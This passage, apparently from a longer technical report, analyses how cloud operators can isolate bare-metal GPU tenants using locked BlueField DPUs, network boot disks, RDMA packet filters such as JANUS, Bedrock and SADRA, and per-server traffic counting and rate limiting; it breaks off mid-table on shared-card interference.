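A card can be in DPU mode and look fully configured while the host still has all its privileges. The operator should therefore check the privileges themselves before giving a tenant root:

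| Where | Check | Result on a locked card |
|---|---|---|
| Arm cores | `mlxprivhost` query with the `--full` option | Restricted level, and TRUE for all four "disable" settings (RShim, tracer, counters, port ownership) |
| BMC | `HostPrivilegeConfig`, read over Redfish | "Restricted", with every permission disabled or false |
| Host | `mlxconfig` query of the mode setting | "RO", for read-only, beside the setting |
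| Host | Attempt to dump the Arm side's registers through RShim | Failure, because the host has no RShim device |

The two checks on the host are useful only while the operator still trusts the host. A tenant with root could replace `mlxconfig` with a program that prints whatever the operator expects, so checks made after a tenant gets root should come from the Arm cores or the BMC.

The BMC's general "Mode" field doesn't show whether a card is locked. It has only two values, for DPU mode and NIC mode, so an unlocked card and a locked one both report DPU mode. DPF has run automatic health checks on the DPU's mode since version 26.4, but a check of the mode alone could also miss whether the card is locked. The tools also number the modes differently. Setting the mode to 1 selects NIC mode with `mlxconfig` but DPU mode with the BMC's older IPMI commands.

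NVIDIA's documents disagree about when the restrictions take effect:

- For `mlxprivhost`, NVIDIA writes that the restricted level applies immediately. The tracer, counter and port-ownership settings need a firmware reset, and RShim needs a power cycle.
- An older description by NVIDIA calls for a graceful shutdown and a power cycle if an administrator uses any of the four options.
- For changes through the BMC, NVIDIA always requires a power cycle.

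The safe choice is to power-cycle the server after any change and then run the checks. This is especially important with the BMC, which has separate Redfish addresses for current and pending settings. An operator who reads the pending settings might see "Restricted" on a card that is not yet restricted.

NVIDIA's documentation is also inconsistent about whether Redfish can turn on zero-trust mode. A table in its description of the modes marks the option as unavailable by default, but the same document later gives the command for it. The command is probably correct, because *NIC Subsystem Management* gives an equivalent one.

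An administrator can reverse the lock by running `mlxprivhost` on the Arm cores or changing the setting through the BMC. To move a card from zero-trust mode to NIC mode, the administrator must first return it to ordinary DPU mode and reset the system. NVIDIA warns of "undefined behavior" if a card runs in NIC mode with the restrictions still on.

### What the host can still do

To the tenant, a locked BlueField looks like a standard network card. The tenant can install any operating system, load the usual driver and run as root. RDMA works in the normal way, so the host can still:

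- create queue pairs and connect them to other machines;
- register its own memory and GPU memory, and give the rkeys to anyone;
- write descriptors and ring the doorbell without involving the DPU's Arm cores;
- send any data, encrypted or not, to any destination that the rules allow.

Zero-trust mode therefore prevents a tenant from changing the rules but not from misusing the connections they allow. If the rules let server A reach server B, an attacker on A can attack B over that connection. To prevent that, the operator needs narrower rules that the embedded switch can apply.

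NVIDIA supports `mlxprivhost` only on BlueField devices, so an operator cannot use it to lock the host out of the ConnectX-7 cards that carry east-west traffic in most Hopper and Blackwell servers. NVIDIA addresses this problem on Vera Rubin systems with Astra.

### Boot disks over the network

A server also needs a disk. If the disk is local, one tenant's software could stay on it and affect the next tenant. If the cloud provider uses network storage instead, the host normally needs access to the storage network and a password that an attacker with root could steal.

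DOCA SNAP avoids both problems by having the DPU imitate a local disk. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and SNAP Block Bootable* (2026) sets it up as follows:

1. The operator creates a volume on a storage server, 60 GiB in the example, and assigns it to a particular DPU.
2. The DPU connects to the volume over the network with NVMe-oF, a protocol for reaching solid-state drives remotely, which can run over RDMA or TCP.
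3. The DPU presents the volume to the host over PCIe as an ordinary NVMe drive.
4. After a reboot, the host's firmware detects the drive. An administrator installs an operating system on it and sets it as the boot disk.

When the host reads a block, the DPU fetches it from the storage server and returns it as a local drive would. The host needs no storage password or direct connection to the server. After a tenant leaves, the operator can delete the volume and attach a clean one. A tenant who managed to disable the DPU would lose the boot disk along with the network.

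SNAP doesn't keep the tenant's operating system trustworthy. A tenant with root can write to the disk as they could to any other disk, and malware on it will survive reboots until the operator replaces the volume. The DPU handles every block, so it could read the tenant's data unless the host encrypts it.

The example is a demonstration, and NVIDIA does not support the storage server software for production. Operators should also not copy its management network as listed, because root on a host could try to log in to the BMC that locks that host's card. NVIDIA lists an interface on each worker server in the same address range as the cards' BMCs, and the management switch puts all its ports in one network. The original zero-trust example lists no such interface on the hosts.

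### AWS Nitro and Armada

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its Nitro System in 2017. It resembles a locked DPU, but AWS both designs the chips and firmware and runs the servers. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, its cards are logically isolated and physically separate from the main board, though they usually share the board's enclosure, power supply and PCIe bus.

On a bare-metal server, where AWS runs no hypervisor, the Nitro Controller starts, stops and resets the main board through a private BMC connection and a dedicated security chip, as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains. This gives the card more control over the server than the DPU has in NVIDIA's examples, where an administrator has to power-cycle the host by hand.

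AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter lets programs bypass the kernel, as RDMA does, but uses a transport protocol that AWS designed and runs on its Nitro cards. A tenant's GPU traffic between servers therefore passes through a card that AWS controls, unlike in a typical DGX server.

Armada's process is closer to DPF's. In Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot*, the software finds the DPU first, gives it network settings and an identity certificate, and updates its firmware if the version is wrong. The host's record waits in the inventory until the DPU is ready.

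| | BlueField-3 with DPF | AWS Nitro | Armada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the card | NVIDIA | AWS | NVIDIA |
| Who controls the card | The operator | AWS | The operator, using Armada's software |
| RDMA-like traffic | Under DPU control only if it uses a BlueField | Passes through Nitro cards | Separated at the switches or on DPUs |
| Evidence for isolation | Public settings that an operator can test | AWS's design papers and an independent review | Armada's documentation |

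AWS publishes the most evidence of the three, but much of it concerns protecting customers from AWS's own staff. AWS (2026) states that no person or system can log in to Nitro hosts or read the memory of customers' machines, and backs this with its service terms. It also cites an independent review of Nitro in support of its confidentiality claims. A provider that rents out bare-metal servers also needs to protect the card from a customer with root, and a finding that operators cannot read customer data does not show that the card is protected.

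The evidence for BlueField's host lockout comes mostly from NVIDIA's documentation, but an operator can test much of it directly by trying each forbidden action as root on a locked server. This test would catch a setting that someone left open, but not a flaw in the firmware that enforces the settings.

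## Filtering RDMA traffic by connection and operation

To stop a host from misusing the connections it is allowed, an operator needs rules that distinguish one RDMA operation from another. The embedded switch's usual rules cannot do this, but researchers have built filters that do so on DPUs, network switches and FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits).

### Ordinary flow rules

A flow rule pairs a match with an action. With DOCA Flow, NVIDIA's programming interface for the embedded switch, a rule can match hardware addresses, IP addresses, and TCP or UDP ports. It can also match fields inside a tunnel, which wraps one packet in another to carry a tenant's private addresses across a shared network. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, the switch can forward a matching packet, drop it, rewrite its addresses, add or remove a tunnel, count it, or limit the rate of its flow.

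NVIDIA's *Virtual Switch on DPU* describes how the Arm cores install these rules in the embedded switch. If an administrator turns this off, packets take the slow path. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Control the flow of RoCE v2 by "Flow Programming"*, a user reported that RoCEv2 traffic fell from 2,700 to 30 megabytes a second. The reply suggested a single rule in the embedded switch that accepts UDP port 4791. This rule would keep the traffic fast but also let through every kind of RDMA operation.

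Adding IP addresses to the rule limits which machines can communicate, but the rule still cannot distinguish a permitted read from a forbidden write, because the two differ only in the opcode.

NVIDIA's hardware can match that opcode too. NVIDIA's *Matching RoCE IB BTH opcode/dest_qp* describes rules that match the opcode and the destination QP number through DPDK, an open-source packet-processing library. Zhou proposed the feature in *ethdev*, a May 2023 patch, and gave monitoring congestion notices as one use. DPDK's 2026 documentation still includes the feature.

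An operator could therefore try to block writes in the embedded switch. The rules would need to cover six opcodes, because a write packet can be the first, middle, last or only packet of its message, and the "last" and "only" types each have a variant that carries a small extra value. NVIDIA's example sends matching packets to a software queue instead of dropping them, so an operator should test blocking before relying on it. These two fields also don't identify the memory that a write will change.

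### The attacks that prompted RDMA filters

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers can predict QP numbers and rkeys. According to *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the resulting attacks could give one tenant access to another's memory, break connections or overload a network card. *NeVerMore* (2022) examined storage systems that use RDMA, and Chen and colleagues cite it for unauthorised requests that disconnect a victim.

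The receiving card checks that the QP number, rkey and memory address are valid, but correctly guessed values pass. Heer and colleagues argue that the SmartNIC should provide the missing protection because it can do so without bringing back the operating system, which would slow RDMA down.

Packets on a standard reliable connection also contain the destination QP's number but not the source QP's, an omission documented in the source code of the packet analyser Wireshark. The receiver therefore has to rely on the source IP address, which an attacker with root can forge. Xing and colleagues attribute one type of impersonation to the missing source QP number.

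### Checking source addresses

The sender's DPU can detect a forged address because it knows which host interface a packet came from. If server A's address is 10.0.1.101, a rule can drop every packet from A's interface that has a different source address, so A cannot impersonate another server.

The receiver's DPU cannot reliably distinguish a forged packet from a genuine one, because both arrive through the same physical port and can have identical headers. Source-address checks on DPUs therefore stop spoofing only if every host that can reach the receiver is behind a DPU that performs them. If a tenant controls the network card on even one server, that tenant can send forged packets onto the network.

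Most Hopper and Blackwell servers have this gap on the east-west network, where the host controls the ConnectX cards. The operator can close it at the switches. In *Bedrock*, the first switch a packet reaches stores which IP address belongs to each of its ports and drops packets that don't match. The switch blocked forged packets that Xing and colleagues injected from another machine.

A switch cannot use this method to separate two tenants on one server, because their packets arrive through the same port. A DPU can separate them if each tenant's virtual machine has its own virtual function on the card. For programs that share one interface, *Bedrock* uses small monitoring programs in the host's kernel to record which process created each QP, which works only while the kernel is trustworthy.

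### What JANUS matches

JANUS, the filter by Chen and colleagues, runs on BlueField-3 and checks every RDMA packet that a server sends or receives. Its rules can use these fields:

| | Setting up or ending a connection | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| RoCEv2 endpoints | Source and destination IP addresses and ports | The same |
| InfiniBand endpoints | Source and destination InfiniBand addresses | The same |
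| RDMA fields | Request type, local QP, destination QP | Destination QP, opcode, memory address |

JANUS ignores the rkey, the packet sequence number and the length of a request. Chen and colleagues argue that these fields serve reliability or the application and do not identify a connection. Leaving out the length weakens the address check, as the example below shows.

A JANUS policy consists of a condition and an action, either "allow" or "deny". The condition can match an exact value, a set of values or a range, and operators can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A central controller turns the policies into rules and sends them to the DPUs.

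The set-up rules match only packets of the RDMA connection manager, a standard protocol for opening and closing connections. Many programs instead exchange QP numbers over an ordinary TCP connection, which these rules would not match. The rules for moving data still apply to these programs.

### One policy in detail

In the paper's main example, an operator wants only 10.0.1.101 to use an RDMA service on 10.0.1.105, and only for reading. The operator writes four policies, all for traffic to 10.0.1.105:

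| Policy | Traffic | Action |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Connection requests and replies from 10.0.1.101 for QPs 200 and 500 | Allow |
| p2 | Other connection requests and replies from 10.0.1.0/24, the 256 addresses that start with 10.0.1 | Deny |
| p3 | Reads from 10.0.1.101 to QPs 200 and 500, at memory addresses 0x1000 to 0x2000 | Printed as "deny" |
| p4 | All operations from 10.0.1.0/24, at any memory address | Deny |

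The "deny" in p3 is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text describes p3 as the policy that permits the read. With "deny", p3 would also be redundant, since p4 already blocks the same packets. 10.0.1.101 could then open a connection but never use it. Other listings in the paper also contain errors, such as two policies named p13.

With p3 corrected to "allow", and with p3 taking priority over p4, the filter would treat four requests to 10.0.1.105 as follows:

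- A read from 10.0.1.101 to QP 200 at address 0x1800 matches p3 and passes.
- A write from the same machine to the same QP and address matches only p4, so the DPU drops it.
- A read from 10.0.1.102 also matches only p4, and the DPU drops it.
- A read from 10.0.2.7 matches none of the four policies. Whether it passes depends on a default that the example does not set.

The priority matters because the permitted read matches both p3 and p4. The policy language has no priority field, and Chen and colleagues suggest that operators resolve conflicts with existing network-verification tools before installing rules.

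The policy also does not limit the length of a read, because JANUS does not match on length. A one-gigabyte read starting at 0x1000 passes p3 just as a 64-byte read does. The receiving card would still block access beyond the registered memory region, but the policy cannot reliably limit access to part of a region. A program that needs to share 4 KiB should therefore register only those 4 KiB.

The policy may also be too strict in one respect. When 10.0.1.101 reads a lot of data over a busy network, its card may send 10.0.1.105 congestion notices to make it slow down. These have their own opcode, and p4 denies every opcode that p3 does not allow. An operator would probably need another rule to let them through.

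QP numbers are harder to filter by than IP addresses because the card assigns a number each time a program creates a QP. A rule for QP 200 becomes useless, or applies to the wrong connection, once the program reconnects under another number. To filter by QP, the operator needs a reliable way to learn the numbers and has to update the rules often.

### Looking up rules at network speed

JANUS divides the work between the DPU's two kinds of processor. The Arm cores receive policies and turn them into fixed-size rules. The DPA's many small threads compare packets with those rules, since each packet needs only a short, independent check.

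Most of the design deals with slow memory. A DPA thread needs about 13 nanoseconds to read its own 1 KB cache, 40 for the caches that all threads share, 69 for the DPA's main memory and 318 for the Arm cores' memory. The 300,000 rules in the main test, at 16 bytes each, take up 4.8 MB:

300,000 × 16 bytes = 4,800,000 bytes

The shared caches hold only 4.5 MB in total, so the full table does not fit.

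The caches also load data in blocks of 64 bytes. When a thread looks up one popular rule, three neighbours that it may never need come along and take up space. JANUS therefore keeps two levels of tables:

1. The complete table is in the DPA's main memory.
2. Each thread has a small table of up to 64 recently used rules, which just fits in its own cache.
3. For each packet, the thread searches its small table first and turns to the complete table only if it finds no match.
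4. When it finds a rule in the complete table, it copies the rule to the small table and evicts the one it has gone longest without using.

This helps most when a few connections carry most of the traffic. *Enabling Packet Spraying over Commodity RNICs with In-Network Support* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes AI training as having few connections per machine and large transfers.

The two ends of a range of 64-bit addresses would fill a 16-byte rule, leaving no room for IP addresses or a QP number. The test rules must therefore have stored ranges in a compact form or left them out, so the speed results may not apply to rules with full address ranges.

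If the DPU activated new rules one at a time, it would enforce a mixture of old and new policy until the update finished. JANUS instead prepares a second copy of the table while the threads keep using the first, then switches all threads to the new copy at once. In a test with 100 rules that blocked a flow, traffic dropped to zero in one step, whereas it declined gradually when the rules took effect one by one.

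The other problem is that a message from an Arm core interrupts a DPA thread for tens of microseconds. JANUS therefore reserves some threads for updates and sends many rules in each message. Reserving threads does little to slow the filter, which performed slightly better with 128 threads than with all 190.

### The cost of filtering

Chen and colleagues directly connected two servers, each with a BlueField-3, over a 200 Gb/s link. They tested two kinds of traffic. One imitated large language model (LLM) training, with payloads of at least 1 KB per packet. The other imitated a key-value store (a simple database), with requests of 88 to 1,480 bytes.

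| | LLM, with JANUS | LLM, no filtering | Key-value, with JANUS | Key-value, no filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 195 Gb/s | 197 Gb/s | 102 Gb/s | 121 Gb/s |
| 99th-percentile latency | 4.33 µs | 3.64 µs | 4.5 µs | 3.65 µs |
| DPA utilisation | 97.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

On LLM traffic, the filter reduced throughput by 1% and added 0.69 microseconds to the 99th-percentile packet latency. On key-value traffic, it reduced throughput by 16%. JANUS does one lookup per packet regardless of packet size, so smaller packets require more lookups for the same amount of data.

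The "no filtering" columns may not show ordinary RDMA. Chen and colleagues describe this baseline as RDMA without access control, but the DPA was about 94% busy on LLM traffic. In ordinary RDMA, the card's fixed hardware handles the packets and the DPA is almost idle. The baseline probably also sent packets through the DPA, but without looking up any rules.

Checking an empty queue can also register as thread activity. However, utilisation was higher with key-value traffic than with LLM traffic, which suggests that the threads were handling packets. If so, the table shows the overhead of the lookup but not the overhead of diverting traffic from the hardware path to the DPA. An operator would need a test against plain hardware RDMA to measure the full overhead.

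The results may not hold on faster links either. A BlueField-3 can carry 400 Gb/s, twice the speed of the test link, and a BlueField-4 can carry 800 Gb/s with the same number of DPA threads. If the threads really were 98% busy in the test, they had little capacity left for more traffic.

Large GPU transfers could run into a tighter limit. JANUS sends all packets of a connection to the same thread, because RDMA copes badly with packets that arrive out of order. With 128 threads, the average load per thread was:

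195 Gb/s ÷ 128 = 1.5 Gb/s

JANUS gives new connections to the least busy threads, which raised throughput by more than 70% in the tests, but it does not split a connection between threads. In the paper's plots of a single thread during updates, throughput stays below 1.25 Gb/s. If a thread cannot go much faster than this, neither can a connection. The tests reached 195 Gb/s by spreading traffic over many connections, but a training job may try to send most of that over a few. The evidence for JANUS is therefore stronger for clouds with many moderate flows than for a training cluster.

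Chen and colleagues think the filter would be better placed in the network card's fixed RDMA hardware, but only a manufacturer could put it there.

### Writes longer than one packet

JANUS can limit writes to a range of memory addresses, but most packets of a long write contain no address. ManKier's *packet.transport.ib* documents a packet decoder based on release 1.3 of the InfiniBand specification, which defines the RDMA headers that RoCEv2 also uses. The header that contains the memory address, the RETH, appears only in the first packet of a request. The opcode table in O'Reilly's *RC Message Transfer Primer* also shows that data directly follows the base header in the "middle" and "last" packets of a write.

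A write of 1 GiB in packets of 4,096 bytes illustrates the scale:

2³⁰ bytes ÷ 2¹² bytes per packet = 2¹⁸ = 262,144 packets

Only one of these 262,144 packets has an address. The receiving card records where the write began and places each packet's data after the previous packet's. JANUS is stateless, meaning that it checks each packet separately and keeps no such record.

Reads avoid the problem because a request to read 1 GiB is a single packet that contains both the address and the length, and the data comes back in the responses. Policy p3 can therefore check the starting address of every read.

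Chen and colleagues do not discuss write packets without an address. Their sample policies for writes allow a certain range and then deny addresses from zero to infinity, which leaves it unclear whether a packet with no address matches the second rule. A stateless filter has two workable ways to treat such packets:

- It can drop them. Programs could then make only single-packet writes, so sending 1 GiB would take 262,144 separate requests.
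- It can let them through if the endpoints, QP and opcode are allowed, and rely on its check of the first packet.

In a middle packet, the bytes where an address would normally be are data that the sender can choose freely, so a filter should not read them as an address.

Letting the remaining packets through is more practical, and the receiving card reduces the risk. If the filter drops the first packet, the rest arrive with a gap in their sequence numbers. Under RDMA's traditional recovery method, the card discards everything after a gap until the sender retransmits the missing packet, so the forbidden write never takes effect.

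The filter should also check the length in the first packet to confirm that the whole write fits in the permitted range. It then relies on the card to reject data beyond that length. Xing and colleagues report that cards treat inconsistent lengths as an error, but the error shuts down the connection, which gives an attacker a way to disrupt it.

A stateful filter could work without this help. For each connection, it would store the next sequence number, the current address and the number of bytes left. JANUS already sends each connection to a fixed thread, which could hold these values, but the thread would have to update them for every packet.

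Some newer networks avoid the problem. With adaptive routing, switches send packets of the same transfer along different paths, so they often arrive out of order. Liu and colleagues explain that ConnectX-6, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards therefore put the memory address in every packet, which lets the receiver place each one immediately. On such a network, a stateless filter could check the address in all 262,144 packets. An operator should capture some traffic to see which format the cards use before writing rules for memory addresses.

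### Filtering in the switch or the host

*Bedrock* puts its filter in a programmable switch at the top of a server rack. FreeFlow, a system for containers that Kim, Yu and colleagues published in 2019, uses software on the host. SADRA uses SmartNICs at both ends of a request.

| | Where it checks | How it identifies the sender | Works with a hostile host kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | DPUs | Packet headers | Yes |
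| *Bedrock* | Top-of-rack switch | Switch port and packet headers | Only between different servers |
| FreeFlow | Host software | Calls to its own software layer | No |
| SADRA | SmartNICs at both ends | Authenticated tokens | Yes |

FreeFlow was much slower than the hardware filters. Chen and colleagues measured 24.6 Gb/s on LLM traffic and a 99th-percentile latency of 65 microseconds, and it fully occupied one processor core. An attacker with root access could also switch it off, so it would not meet the threat model for a DPU.

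*Bedrock*, a closer rival to JANUS, checks both the start and the end of each memory request, which closes the length gap in JANUS. Its main constraint is the specialized switch memory that matches ranges. A memory address has 48 bits, but the switch can match ranges on at most 20 bits at a time, so *Bedrock* splits each address into pieces. It saves space by grouping rules whose addresses start with the same bits and, if the operator accepts less precision, by checking whole 4 KiB pages. Even so, the switch held no more than about 30,000 rules in tests, whereas Chen and colleagues tested JANUS with up to a million.

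The two papers disagree about how well *Bedrock* performs. Chen and colleagues measured 198 Gb/s on LLM traffic but only 19.2 Gb/s on key-value traffic. Xing and colleagues, using slower 25 Gb/s cards, found that it reduced throughput by about 1% on average for requests from 16 to 4,096 bytes. The tests are not directly comparable, but a switch chip normally handles packets at a nearly constant speed, so the sixfold shortfall against unfiltered RDMA on key-value traffic probably comes more from the test set-up than from the filter.

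The latency comparison also favours JANUS. Chen and colleagues measured 7.06 microseconds for *Bedrock*, and explain that traffic between two tenants on the same server had to go to the switch and back. Traffic between GPU servers crosses the switch anyway, so it would not have that extra delay.

Chen and colleagues also list packet injection and connection flooding as attacks that *Bedrock* cannot stop. When Xing and colleagues tested *Bedrock* against both, it blocked the injected packets and capped the number of QPs per user. Their result is more convincing because it comes from a direct test. Chen and colleagues may have considered only *Bedrock*'s access rules and not its source checks and monitoring.

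Connection flooding is harder for JANUS to stop. Its sample policy refuses connection requests from blacklisted addresses, but it cannot stop a permitted tenant from opening too many connections, because a stateless filter cannot count them. The host's kernel does not help either, because it does not track how much of the card's memory each tenant's QPs occupy (*MTRDMA*, 2026).

Xing and colleagues also ran *Bedrock* on a programmable 40 Gb/s Netronome network card. It stopped the same attacks, but throughput fell by up to 53%, compared with at most 3.2% on the switch. Latency varied by up to 12 microseconds on the card and by less than 0.5 microseconds on the switch. The card is much older and slower than a BlueField-3, so the results are weak evidence about today's DPUs. They illustrate that performance on a card with programmable processors depends on the rules and the traffic, while performance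 on a switch chip stays steady.

### Tokens in place of header fields

JANUS and Bedrock filter requests using fields that the sender's software may have forged, and add checks to make forgery harder. SADRA attaches a capability to each request as proof of permission. This 256-bit token specifies a range of memory and the operations allowed there. It includes a cryptographic tag that host software cannot forge, so guessing a valid capability is much harder than guessing an rkey.

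A request goes through two checks:

1. The program submits its capability with the request. The sender's SmartNIC verifies the tag, the memory range and the operation. It also checks that the request came through the hardware queue of the process that owns the capability.
2. The SmartNIC replaces the token with one for the whole server and sends the request on.
3. The SmartNIC at the memory's end compares the request with its own record of current permissions, and only then allows access.

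Rasifard and colleagues argue that both the sending and receiving cards need to check requests. The receiving card cannot identify which process on a compromised host made a request, so the sending card has to check that. But the sending card's information may be outdated. For example, if a program gives another server access to some memory and later withdraws it, that server's card may not have received the update yet and would let a request through, while the receiving card already has the update and would block it.

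JANUS could have the same delay. Its atomic updates keep the table on one DPU consistent, but two DPUs may switch to a new policy at slightly different times. Because JANUS checks packets at both ends, an operator who wants to withdraw access quickly should update the DPU next to the memory first.

The SADRA prototype ran on FPGA cards with 100 Gb/s links. At the highest load, throughput was 89.542 Gb/s with the checks and 89.545 Gb/s without them. The checks added less than a microsecond to the average round trip in every configuration. The baseline used the same cards and route, so the comparison isolates the effect of the checks. The checks run in dedicated circuits, so they don't compete for processor time.

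However, the prototype carried its requests over TCP/IP rather than RoCEv2. Its results do not show that the same checks would fit into a commercial RDMA card at 400 or 800 Gb/s. Existing RDMA programs also have no capabilities to submit, so an operator would need new software as well as new cards at both ends. JANUS and *Bedrock*, by contrast, work with unmodified RDMA programs.

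## Counting and limiting RDMA traffic

A filter restricts which RDMA operations may pass, but an attacker could still move an entire AI model over a connection it allows. To notice or slow such a transfer, the operator has to count the data leaving each server and limit its rate.

### What the hardware counts

BlueField and ConnectX cards count traffic at several points on a packet's route. The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) groups the counters by location, and a DPU adds those in its embedded switch. They differ in who can read or reset them once the operator has restricted the host:

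| Counter | What it covers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical port | Everything that crosses the port, including the DPU's own traffic | The Arm cores. The host can read it unless the operator disables counter reads |
| Virtual function | Traffic of one slice of the card | Whoever runs the driver for that slice or for the main interface it belongs to |
| Flow rule | Packets that match one rule in the embedded switch | The Arm cores only |
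| RDMA totals for a link | RDMA packets and bytes, sent and received | Whoever runs the RDMA driver for that link |
| Queue pair | Traffic of selected QPs | The same |

The virtual-function counters with obvious names, such as `tx_vport_unicast_bytes`, exclude RDMA traffic, which has its own counters. An operator who watched only the obvious ones would see almost nothing while a server sent a terabyte by RDMA.

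Counters for single QPs are fairly new. Haddad's *RDMA/mlx5* added Linux counters for the RDMA packets and bytes that a link sends and receives. A related patch set, Romanovsky's *Add optional-counters binding support* (2025), let users attach such counters to chosen QPs, where previously they covered only a whole link. According to Arch Linux's *rdma statistic*, an administrator can have the kernel attach a counter to each new QP automatically and group the QPs by type or by process.

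These counters help identify which program is busy, but they are poor evidence against an untrusted host. The tenant's kernel creates the tenant's QPs and attaches their counters, so an attacker with root could detach a counter or report false values. The link totals are also easy to reset. Haddad explains that the packet and byte counts for one direction share a counter, which resets once an administrator has removed both counts.

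The virtual-function counters have the same problem on a bare-metal server, because NVIDIA lets the main interface's driver read them and the tenant runs that driver. The operator should therefore rely on flow-rule and physical-port counters, read from the Arm cores. A flow rule that matches a destination QP number can also count traffic for a single connection, as long as the connection keeps that number.

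### Counting by direction

Firewall logs usually record who opened a connection, and people tend to assume that the opener of an outgoing connection is the one sending data out. With RDMA this assumption fails, because either side can start a transfer in either direction:

| Operation | Who starts it | Whose card sends the data |
|---|---|---|
| Server A writes to server B | A | A |
| Server A reads from server B | A | B |
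| Server B reads from server A | B | A |

In the last case, an attacker on B holds an rkey for a block of A's memory and sends one small request for 1 GiB, which A's card returns in full. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked rkey lets an attacker steal data quickly, and that software checks on the server would miss the theft.

If the operator counted only the data in requests that A started, this transfer would not appear in the count. A counter of outbound bytes at A's port would include all of it. A limiter likewise has to act on the card that sends the data, which for a read is the card that received the request.

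An outbound count includes some traffic that is not theft. A's card sends acknowledgements when A receives a large write. Retransmitted packets also count twice. Both are normally small compared with a bulk transfer.

### The token bucket

The usual way to enforce a rate is a token bucket. Tokens stand for bytes that the sender may transmit. They arrive at a constant rate *r* until the bucket holds its maximum, *B*. If the bucket held *n* tokens at the last check, then after a time *t* it holds:

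min(*B*, *n* + *r* × *t*)

A packet of *L* bytes conforms to the limit if the bucket holds at least *L* tokens, and the meter then removes *L* of them. Over any period *T*, conforming traffic cannot exceed *B* + *r* × *T* bytes.

Suppose the limit is 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB a second, and the bucket holds 1 MB. A host that has been idle starts to send at 100 Gb/s, or 12,500 MB a second. The bucket loses tokens at the difference between the two rates, so it is empty after:

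1 MB ÷ (12,500 − 125) MB/s = 0.00008 s = 80 microseconds

In that time the host sends about 1 MB at full speed. After that, tokens for one 4,096-byte packet arrive every 33 microseconds, but the host produces a packet every 0.33 microseconds, so only one packet in a hundred conforms.

A larger bucket allows longer bursts and adds little to what an attacker can steal. Even with a 1 GB bucket, an attacker could steal only a thousandth of a 1 TB model before the limit took effect.

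### Policing and shaping

The operator has to either drop the other 99 packets with a policer or delay them with a shaper until there are enough tokens.

Policing needs no storage and suits a switch chip, but RDMA handles loss badly. With the traditional recovery method, the sender has to repeat the missing packet and all that followed it. On a 100 Gb/s connection with a round trip of 10 microseconds, about 30 packets of 4,096 bytes are on their way at any moment. If a policer drops one packet in a hundred, the sender repeats about 30 for every hundred it delivers:

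100 ÷ (100 + 30) = 77%

Dropping 1% of the packets thus costs nearly a quarter of the throughput.

The loss is far worse when the sender greatly exceeds the limit, as in the token-bucket example. Most packets that pass the policer arrive after a gap in the sequence, so the receiver discards them even though they used up tokens. If the sender keeps cycling through the same 30 packets, each one that passes has about a 1 in 30 chance of being the next in sequence, so a limit of 1 Gb/s would deliver roughly 33 Mb/s of useful data. This estimate is crude because congestion control may slow the sender and improve the result, while timeouts may worsen it. Cards that can resend only the missing packets lose less.

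In *Harmonic*, Lou, Kong and colleagues (2024) rule out simply dropping excess RDMA packets for this reason. The case against dropping packets is less clear for a security limit. If legitimate traffic never comes near the limit, the penalty falls only on the attacker, so a policer is acceptable. But the operator should not count on the penalty, since an attacker could use a transport that tolerates loss and get the full 1 Gb/s.

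Shaping avoids the loss but requires memory to hold the waiting data. If the host sends at 100 Gb/s and the DPU forwards 1 Gb/s, the excess would fill the 32 GB of memory on a BlueField-3 in under three seconds. A shaper for RDMA therefore works best inside the card's RDMA hardware, before the card has fetched the data. The data can then stay in host or GPU memory until the card is ready to send it.

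### Rate limiters in RDMA cards

RDMA cards already contain such shapers, because congestion control needs them. The card works out a sending time for each packet, sorts the packets by time and sends each one when it is due. Spacing packets evenly like this is called pacing. *Fast, Scalable, and Accurate Rate Limiter for RDMA NICs* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites production results in which many machines sent to one at the same time, and turning pacing off led to 29% packet loss and an 18-fold rise in average round-trip time.

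A BlueField-3 can apply a separate limit to each QP, but its total throughput falls when there are many. Wang and colleagues connected two of the cards directly and limited each QP to an equal share of the 200 Gb/s link. With one QP, the card carried 199.3 Gb/s. Beyond about 1,000 QPs the total began to fall, and with 16,384 it was 134.8 Gb/s. The link stayed full when the limits were off, and also when 10,000 QPs each had a limit of 100 Gb/s, so the limiter is probably at fault, not the software that sets the rates.

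Sorting probably keeps rate limiters from matching the speed of RDMA cards. With 16,000 connections, a limiter that sorts every connection before sending each packet handled 34.5 million packets a second, while an RDMA card can reach 110 million. Tassel, a design by Wang and colleagues, takes several packets from each connection it picks and then sorts only those packets. On an FPGA with the same number of connections, it reached 125 million packets a second and accurately enforced limits from 100 Kb/s to 100 Gb/s.

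A limit per QP is not enough to stop theft, because the host decides how many QPs to create. Ten thousand QPs at 100 Kb/s each add up to 1 Gb/s. The operator also needs a limit on the whole port or virtual function.

*Harmonic* takes another route and slows senders with the congestion notices that RDMA cards already obey. A program on the host compares each tenant's traffic with its allowance and, if the tenant is over, forges notices to the cards that send the tenant's data. The time between batches of notices, in microseconds, is:

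max(200, 500 × (1 − (current rate − target rate) ÷ target rate))

A tenant with a target of 10 Gb/s gets a batch every 350 microseconds if it sends at 13 Gb/s, and every 200 microseconds, the minimum interval, if it sends at 20 Gb/s. Lou and colleagues found that the system reacted to overuse within a millisecond. The system does not need to drop packets.

This works only if the sending card keeps acting on the notices. On a locked BlueField, the host cannot replace the congestion-control algorithm, but a tenant with full control of a ConnectX card might be able to. *Harmonic* also depends on a modified driver in the host's kernel, so as it stands it does not meet the threat model for a DPU.

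### Tenants that share a card

Bandwidth limits do not stop one tenant from slowing another on the same card, because tenants also share its caches and processing units. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation*, built a test suite called Husky to find such interference. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, ran similar attacks on a BlueField-3 where each container had its own virtual function. *MTRDMA* repeated one of Husky's attacks on a ConnectX-6.

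| Source | What the attacker did | Victim before | Victim during |
|---|---|---|---|
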